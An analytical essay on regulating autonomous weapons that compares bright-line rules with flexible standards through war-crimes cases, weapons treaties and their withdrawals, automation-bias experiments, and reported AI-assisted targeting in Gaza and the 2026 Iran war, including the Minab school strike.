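States could answer this by letting a strong safeguard on one question make up for a weak one on another. The gun leaves little time for judgment, but it fires at fast incoming missiles, which are almost never civilian objects. If nobody looks at the scene in the last minute, a rule might allow the weapon to attack only military equipment in places that civilians are unlikely to reach. That rule would permit the gun on the open sea and the radar-seeking munition, but not the unwatched munition in the city.

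But missile defenses over populated areas would also break the rule. They would need an exception, as they would under the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, and governments would ask for exceptions for other weapons. Each exception would bring the rule closer to the case-by-case judgment it was supposed to limit.

The CCW's consensus rule makes a demanding minimum even less likely. The American objection is therefore a strong prediction of what the Geneva talks can produce, but a weaker reason to define nothing. Even a loose minimum would exclude weapons whose area and duration of operation nobody has limited, or whose effects nobody has assessed. It would change little for American forces but could matter more for the forces of governments that have no policy like the directive.

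## Bright-line rules and flexible standards in the laws of armed conflict

Governments have regulated other weapons, from poison gas to mines, with both fixed rules and case-by-case standards. Most of those weapons were far simpler than a drone that searches for its own targets, but their history gives some idea of how either kind of law would work for autonomous weapons.

### What each form costs

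Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), compares the two forms by who has to work out what the law requires, and when. Under a rule, lawmakers do that work before anyone acts, by gathering facts, imagining cases and agreeing on a line. Under a standard, they leave most of it to the people who must obey the law and to the courts that judge them later. Standards therefore take less work to write than rules but more to apply. This difference in timing is separate from complexity, since a rule can have a page of exceptions and a standard can be a single word.

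Rules and standards both lead to mistakes. A rule such as a speed limit fits unusual cases badly, and people may misread a standard such as the duty to drive carefully.

A simplified version of the comparison gives each form a total cost:

total cost = W + n × (A + E)

W is the cost of writing the law, n is the number of cases, A is the cost of applying the law to one case, and E is the average harm from mistakes in one case. A rule normally has a higher W and a lower A. If its A and E together are lower than the standard's, it becomes the cheaper choice after a certain number of cases:

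break-even n = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ amount the rule saves per case

The table is based on invented costs in arbitrary units: 1,000 to write a rule and 100 to write a standard, then 1 to apply the rule to each case and 5 to apply the standard.

| Situation | Rule, A + E | Standard, A + E | Rule, total for 1,000 cases | Standard, total for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5,000 | 8,100 |
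| Varied cases | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 11,000 | 8,100 |
| Varied cases, with people judging their own conduct | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 11,000 | 12,100 |

When cases are similar, the rule saves 4 units of cost per case, so it recovers the extra 900 units spent writing it after 225 cases. When cases vary a lot, the rule produces more mistakes, and the standard costs less regardless of the number of cases. The United States assumes that cases vary in this way when it argues against a fixed level of human judgment.

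In war, the party using force applies the standard itself. An attacker decides whether the civilian harm it expects is excessive, mostly using information that nobody else has, and it has a stake in the answer. It also knows better than outsiders how much a precaution would burden it, and can exaggerate the burden. If this bias raises the harm from mistakes under the standard from 3 units to 7, the rule becomes the better choice again after 450 cases. These figures are invented, so they don't measure the bias in real wars, but they show that varied circumstances alone don't make a standard the better choice.

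In domestic law, courts limit this bias and gradually make standards more definite. After enough judgments about drivers who skidded, lawyers can say fairly exactly what careful driving on ice requires. Courts can rarely do this for military attacks because few cases about excessive harm reach them.

### "Excessive" harm and the reasonable commander

The law on proportionality sets no acceptable ratio of civilian deaths to tanks destroyed. Some of the most detailed guidance comes from the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this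 test, a commander who sincerely but unreasonably expected little harm can still be guilty. But a court must judge the decision on the information available at the time.

The judges considered two shells that hit a football tournament in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja on June 1, 1993. About 200 people were watching, including many children. The shells killed more than ten people and injured about a hundred. A majority found no evidence that the besieging forces knew about the tournament, and treated the attack as indiscriminate shelling of a civilian area. They added that it would have been unlawful even if the gunners had known enemy soldiers were there and aimed at them, because the expected harm to such a crowd was clearly excessive.

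That conclusion is convincing, but the case was easy. The judges did not have to decide how many spectators would have been too many, so the case offers little guidance to a commander who sees twenty bystanders near a target.

NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia raised harder cases. The prosecutor of the tribunal, the ICTY, asked a committee whether any of the bombing called for a criminal investigation. In its 2000 report, published by the ICTY, the committee listed questions that the proportionality test leaves open. These include how to value military gain relative to civilian lives, what to count, over what time and area, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces to spare civilians. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh these things the same way. It suggested using the judgment of a "reasonable military commander",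 whereas the Galić judges later referred only to a reasonably well-informed person.

NATO aircraft released 23,614 munitions and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 47 munitions. The committee saw no sign in these totals that the campaign aimed to cause substantial civilian casualties. But the average can't be used to judge whether any particular strike was lawful.

One strike, on the state television building in Belgrade, killed 16 civilians, and broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. The committee concluded that the deaths, though "unfortunately high", did not appear clearly disproportionate, partly because it treated the strike as one part of a wider attack on Yugoslav military communications. If it had weighed the 16 deaths against only a few hours without television, it might well have decided the opposite.

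The committee recommended against investigating any of the bombing. It wrote that in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. It had worked only from documents, most of them public, and had not visited Yugoslavia. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms.

The requirement to take "feasible" precautions raises similar problems. For part of the campaign, NATO aircraft avoided air defenses by staying above 15,000 feet, where a pilot might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in this, and thought that modern technology had allowed crews to distinguish targets properly in the vast majority of cases.

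Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, makes "feasible" somewhat more definite. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Commanders have to consider the effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, whether fences or warnings could protect them, and what alternatives are available. Two commanders could still consider the same factors and reach different decisions.

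### A number chosen by judges

The Yugoslavia tribunal tried to assess shelling more exactly by using a fixed distance in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general charged over the 1995 shelling of Knin and three other towns. According to Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, which reproduces the reasoning, the trial judges presumed that the Croatian army had aimed a shell at a legitimate target if it landed within 200 meters of one. They counted shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

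The appeal judges found no evidence behind the figure. One expert had estimated the margin of error of similar guns at 18 to 60 meters, a Croatian officer had estimated 70 to 75 meters for another type, and a third witness had suggested 400 meters. The expert's estimate was for a target 14.5 kilometers away, but some of the Croatian guns had fired from up to 12.5 kilometers farther away. Wind and air temperature also affect accuracy, and the trial judges had not explained how their figure allowed for them.

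In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the 200-meter standard was a mistake, according to a transcript published by the ICTY. They then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The dissenting judges did not think the convictions depended on that standard.

This outcome is more a reason to choose a number carefully than a reason to avoid one. The trial judges chose theirs after the shelling, without measurements to support it. States that wanted to limit how far an autonomous weapon may stray from its search area would first need test data, and would have to specify which weapons and conditions the limit covers.

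### Bans on types of weapon

For some weapons, states have agreed on a ban, so commanders don't have to weigh each use.

| Weapon | What the treaty bans | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, and tear gas as a method of warfare | Chemicals for industry and medicine, and tear gas for policing |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently | Lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs, even if they sometimes injure eyes |
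| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them | Anti-vehicle mines, and charges that a soldier sets off |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions | A few types with a small number of heavy, target-seeking submunitions |

Even these bans leave room for argument. The chemical ban depends on what a chemical is for, because chlorine can purify drinking water or fill a bomb. The laser protocol depends on what the designers intended, though it sets an exact threshold for seriously disabling loss of sight, which is vision below 20/200 on the standard eye chart.

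The mine ban treaty is probably the closest model for a rule about human judgment. The American Claymore is a charge that sprays steel balls in one direction. Under the treaty, a soldier may watch a path and fire a Claymore by hand, but may not attach it to a tripwire. The explosive and the danger to anyone on the path are the same, but with a tripwire nobody decides whether to attack the person who sets it off. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same words as the treaty.

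The rule is easy to understand and mostly easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment. A frightened soldier may fire the Claymore at a noise without checking who is there. The ban only ensures that a person makes the decision, and that person must still follow the ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Limits written as numbers

Some treaties combine a standard with numerical limits. *Amended Protocol II* permits anti-personnel mines but sets technical requirements for them. Each must produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron, so that people can find it later.

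The protocol is stricter about mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance, since nobody can mark where each one lands. No more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

The commander who scatters the mines must still take feasible precautions. The numerical rules limit how long mines laid by mistake can keep killing people, but they don't determine whether laying the minefield was reasonable.

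A numerical limit can put nearly identical cases under different rules. Under the protocol, a mine is not "remotely-delivered" if a launcher on land fires it from less than 500 meters away, provided the army follows the protocol's other rules. A mine launched from 490 meters is therefore exempt from requirements that apply to one launched from 510, although both pose much the same danger to a farmer crossing the field a month later.

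The cluster munitions treaty uses numbers to define what it bans. In the text published by the United Nations, a cluster munition is one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each one weighs more than four kilograms
- each one can detect and engage a single target object
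- each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each one has an electronic feature that deactivates it

The treaty therefore allows a shell with nine suitable submunitions but not one with ten. The difference of one hardly matters in itself, but the drafters had to set the limit somewhere, and anyone with the design documents can check the number.

The third condition can encourage automatic targeting, the technology that later worried people about autonomous weapons. The German SMArt 155, which the United States cites as an example of useful automation, carries two submunitions that each search for a vehicle, and it escapes the ban partly because they find their own targets. The negotiators wanted to prevent explosions over a wide area and unexploded bombs afterward, and automatic target detection helped with that.

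Numerical limits also depend on honest testing. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters expected about 1 percent or fewer to fail. In a 2007 study, the charity Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10 percent had failed in Lebanon in 2006. This was one reason the cluster treaty's negotiators did not consider a promised failure rate enough. A treaty limit on mistaken identifications by autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty, because a weapon can perform much worse in war than on a test range.

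### Compliance, redesign and states that never joined

The ban on blinding lasers has the best record, with no confirmed use of a banned laser in battle. But it may also have been the easiest to obey, because states agreed on it early and kept the lasers they found most useful. Its record may therefore be due as much to how little states gave up as to the strength of the rule.

The chemical ban was harder to achieve, and its record is more mixed. Nearly every state has joined, and international inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used sarin after joining in 2013. UN and chemical weapons investigators held its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The government denied using it. Under a flexible standard, it might have argued that sarin was appropriate in the circumstances, but it could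 not plausibly argue that under the ban.

Redesigning a weapon to avoid a rule is harder to detect than openly breaking the rule, and some treaty wording leaves room for such redesign. *Amended Protocol II* defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Several states attached interpretations when they joined. Austria stated that "primarily" excludes anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. If the device is sensitive enough, the mine can kill a person who brushes against it. The 1997 treaty dropped "primarily" but kept an exception for anti-vehicle mines with these devices.

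Redesigning a weapon to comply with a rule can also achieve what lawmakers wanted. If manufacturers respond to the cluster munitions ban by replacing hundreds of small bombs with two that reliably self-destruct, civilians are safer. Whether a new design evades a rule or improves on the old weapon depends on whether the rule is based on the features that cause the harm.

Many major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China and India, never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is party to the cluster munition treaty, used cluster munitions in 2024 and 2025. The United States announced at least seven transfers of these weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. According to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that campaigns against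 both mines and cluster munitions, the 2026 edition of the annual Cluster Munition Monitor lists 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so.

The United States, Russia, China and India did accept the CCW protocol limiting mines. This suggests a trade-off in which complete bans protect people better than partial limits but bind fewer of the major military powers. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons need those powers' consent, so they are more likely to produce partial limits.

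National limits are easier to abandon because a government can drop them on its own. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017, before the limit took effect, because it did not have enough replacement weapons ready.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on March 6, 2025. No state had previously withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. Lithuania had never produced, stockpiled or used cluster munitions, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2024), so leaving gave it the option to use them in a future war. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch.

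Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on December 27, 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defense minister, Robertas Kaunas, attributed the decision to the need to strengthen deterrence and defense. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in 2026.

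Ukraine, a party to the mine treaty, could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the war ends. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

These events support the American warning that fixed limits may fail when states face a serious threat. The five governments decided that a limit they had accepted in peacetime was too dangerous to keep beside a hostile neighbor that had never accepted it. If a treaty banned certain autonomous weapons, front-line states might leave it for the same reason, which would weaken the ban where war was most likely.

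But only five of the mine treaty's 166 parties left. In ReliefWeb's *Joint Appeal to Uphold the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-personnel Landmines*, supporters credit the mine and cluster munition bans with saving tens of thousands of lives. That figure can only be an estimate, because nobody can count the mines that armies would have laid without the treaty. Even so, a few withdrawals after 25 years do not undo what the treaty achieved.

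The departures were also public. Each government had to give its reasons, notify the United Nations and wait six months, which gave other states time to object. Under a flexible standard, a government facing the same pressure could decide that the appropriate precautions had changed. It would not need to withdraw from anything, and other states might never find out. Counting withdrawals makes rules look more fragile than standards, because nobody counts the standards that governments have quietly relaxed.

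### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States accepts a fixed rule on human involvement for nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement made no exceptions and used the term "human control", which American delegates have resisted in Geneva.

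The following month, the annual defense authorization act made a similar principle part of US law, as a statement of policy without a penalty. Under the act, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The Biden administration had also promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" both for actions critical to informing the president's decision and for carrying it out.

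A fixed line is more attractive for nuclear weapons than for most other uses of force. In the United States only the president can order their use, so it is clear whose judgment the law should protect. Kaplow's comparison would ordinarily favor a standard for decisions this rare, but a single mistake could kill millions of people, and that possible harm outweighs the effort of writing a rule. The line also puts the United States at little military disadvantage, because its forces already depend on a presidential order.

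The nuclear commitment does not specify how good the president's judgment must be. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles might rely almost entirely on reports from computers and advisers, and the commitment would still serve its purpose of keeping the decision with a person. Washington can therefore accept a fixed requirement for human involvement without fixing the amount. The same requirement might not suit a ship's missile defenses.

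A broader understanding with China may now exist, but its content is uncertain. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

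"Always" sounds like a bright-line rule, but "involved" could mean approving each target or only deciding to launch the weapon. The directive already requires a human to make the launch decision, so under the second reading American forces could keep the agreement without changing anything. If Bessent meant approval of each target, the agreement would conflict with defensive weapons that the United States has used for decades. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to either meaning.

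### Which form suits which part of the problem

The case for rules is stronger for autonomous weapons because they run on software, and a computer can't apply a word such as "feasible" until someone turns it into instructions. Engineers might, for example, program a weapon to attack only if its software identifies an object as a tank with at least 95 percent confidence. That choice turns part of the standard into a rule before the weapon leaves the factory, whether or not a treaty contains one. A treaty rule would let states make some of these choices together instead of leaving them all to each manufacturer and its customer.

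The case for rules is also stronger when the same decision is repeated many times. If an army releases thousands of similar munitions with the same software, a software error can recur in every attack, while a good limit has to be worked out only once. Attackers' bias in judging their own conduct is another reason to prefer rules.

A limit on how long a weapon may search seems especially well suited to a numerical rule, because engineers can test whether a munition shuts down after 30 minutes much as they test whether a mine destroys itself within 30 days. States would need different maximums for open sea and for cities. A rule could also cover the type of target, since the mine treaty already distinguishes mines set off by people from those set off by vehicles. That distinction is clearest at the design stage, and in battle a sensor may still misclassify a person on a motorcycle as a military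 vehicle.

Other parts of the problem favor a standard. No treaty could list every combination of military gain and civilian harm that would make an attack excessive. A required level of accuracy could also soon be out of date, a risk the United States warns of for fixed thresholds in general. It might also encourage developers to build weapons that do well only on the required test.

Software also makes bans harder to enforce. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may run different programs, and an update can let a drone attack without waiting for an operator's approval. A flexible standard has the same problem. Logs of what a weapon's sensors detected could make it easier to judge an attack afterward, but only if the army that holds the logs shares them.

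The mines protocol combines bright-line rules with flexible standards, and states could do the same for autonomous weapons. Engineers would build in fixed limits on search time and types of target, and commanders would still have to judge whether a particular attack was likely to cause excessive harm. The directive already has most of this arrangement, but it leaves the figures to the people who design, approve and use each weapon.

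## Do people exercise judgment when the level is left open?

A flexible standard depends on the people who apply it, and someone who is rushed, tired or too trusting of what a screen shows may exercise very little judgment. The evidence on how often this happens comes from a few well-documented accidents, some experiments, and accounts of two recent wars in which many of the important claims come from unnamed officials.

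### Two air defense disasters

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

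Rogers knew that the aircraft was flying toward his ship and had not answered radio warnings. Crew members also told him that it was descending and had sent a military identification code. He had reason to fear waiting too long, because an Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

The Navy's inquiry found that both of the crew's reports were wrong. The ship's Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. This slightly overstates the computer's role, since it displayed the altitude and the code, but people had to decide what the aircraft was.

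The case supports the American argument that computers do some jobs better than people. It also shows that requiring human approval can achieve little, because Rogers considered the evidence and approved the shot himself. A stricter standard might have helped if it had covered the information he relied on, for example by requiring a second officer to read the altitude from the display before anyone fired.

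Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air defense system made the opposite mistake. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

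*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, including an organizational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board similarly found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense against heavy missile attacks but not with many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board recommended more operator involvement.

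By the board's count, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that had trained mostly against simulated missiles would have no reason to expect such a high share of false alarms.

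The American view that better training could prevent many such failures is only partly convincing, because the Patriot operators had largely done what they were trained to do. Here too, requiring a person to approve each shot would have changed little. A rule that crews must have a current picture of friendly air traffic, or must keep the system out of automatic modes when few missiles are expected, would have addressed the cause more directly.

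### Experiments on trust in machines

Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean trusting a machine's advice too much, and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting advice that deserves trust. The Patriot crews are an example of automation bias, and the Vincennes crew is an example of algorithm aversion. Accidents can't show how common either one is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when an operator checked the screen and made the right decision.

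Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each one. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

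People changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent for people with the least, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

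Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often correct. Participants also had good reason to accept help, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how often following it leads to errors.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

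| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which the person switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching to AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The margins of error are wide, from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, but they do not overlap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, which suggests that they considered how much trust it deserved.

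Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. They count 516 rounds with AI advice, close to the total of about 524 that the design would produce with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions.

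These results are encouraging for the American standard, which relies heavily on training. But cadets are not experienced operators, and a 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit doesn't reproduce the fear or fatigue of combat. The two groups also took the test three years apart, so the study can't show that military training caused the difference. Horowitz formerly directed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, and Samotin works at West Point, so a replication by independent researchers would be valuable.

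Participants in the test also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the machine's. Many real systems show the recommendation first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. A military could use the experiment's sequence as a safeguard, though decisions would take somewhat longer.

Better machines may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The United States expects to rely more on autonomous functions as they improve. If operators check reliable systems less carefully, they may be less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

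### Lavender in Gaza

In the experiments, people judged ten aircraft. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case in which an army reportedly asked people to judge thousands of recommendations. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, described an AI system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Its main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people.

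Officers could adopt the system's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024). One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, just to make sure it was a man. Abraham also reported that the army approved broad use of the lists after checking several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct.

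The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, which had early access to the interviews. The military said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

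Kahn and colleagues also think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer may spend 20 seconds on a name when the rules demand nothing more. But Abraham's account attributes the problem to individual officers who failed to exercise judgment, whereas if Kahn and colleagues are right, senior commanders had exercised it earlier, when they decided how many mistakes were tolerable.

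No public inquiry seems to have settled these questions, but the figures are useful for working out what rapid approval would involve if the sources were right.

### The arithmetic of rapid approval

At 20 seconds a name, one person can approve 180 names an hour. If 10 percent of the names are wrong, that person sees about 18 wrong names an hour. Across 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong.

The number that remains after human review depends on how many the reviewers catch:

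remaining mistakes = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of names, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong names that reviewers catch. All 3,700 wrong names remain if reviewers catch none, and 1,850 remain if they catch half. Checking that a target is male catches a wrong name only if it belongs to a woman, so it would not catch a male police officer or aid worker whom the system has mistaken for a fighter.

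The 10 percent rate is uncertain. If the army's sample contained 300 names, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names on the list of 37,000. This range does not show how many people Israel attacked by mistake, since the sources did not say how many of those listed it attacked.

The next table shows how long a more careful review would take, assuming 50 reviewers who each work eight hours a day.

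| Time per name | Names per person per hour | Person-hours for 37,000 names | Working days for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 206 | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 1,233 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6,167 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 37,000 | 93 |

A large intelligence service could have spent ten minutes on each name. Rogers could not ask for more time on the Vincennes, but an army that compiles a list of people chooses how fast to work through it and how many reviewers to assign. Reviewers can usually check in advance whether someone belongs to an armed group, though some checks, such as whether children are in the house, can't be made until the night of the strike.

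Lavender only recommended targets, and the American directive does not bind Israeli officers. The Lieber Institute commentary, which uses Gaza to criticize the American standard, accepts that the systems and rules there differ markedly from American doctrine. The rate of approvals still supports the criticism, but it also shows the weakness of a minimum that requires only human approval, since 180 approvals an hour would meet that requirement. An American training rule or an international standard would do more to ensure judgment if it specified what the reviewer must examine.

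### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, also used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven.

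The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in written testimony in May that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily use of AI data eightfold. He said Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". They had also shortened the time Central Command needed to coordinate its targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that steps which once took hours or days took minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the war, an army unit using Maven had needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

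Staff numbers alone aren't enough to tell what a reduction from 2,000 people to 20 means. Software could have taken over copying, sorting and message-passing, which would leave the remaining people more time to think, or far fewer people could have looked at each target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved strikes, according to the aggregator Particle News. Outsiders have had little means of checking this. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it" when asked whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used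 the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

Public evidence shows that AI helped American forces choose targets quickly and on a large scale, but it doesn't show how long people spent on each target, what they saw or how often they rejected the AI's recommendations.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. Other counts vary. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had its own website.

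The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed part of that report with its own sources. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against recent imagery, according to The New York Times (2026).

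Accounts of why nobody caught the error rely on unnamed sources. Three told CNN that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is true, people ignored correct advice from the software, as happened on the Vincennes.

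Sources disagree about AI's part in the mistaken strike on an Iranian school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report, but its headline overstates the finding by naming only AI out of the four causes.

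Both accounts could be true. People had left the wrong entry in the database years before the war, and overreliance on AI is also a human failing. An analyst with several hours to spend on the site might have found the school's website. But more automation could also have helped. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think automatically comparing entries with public sources such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

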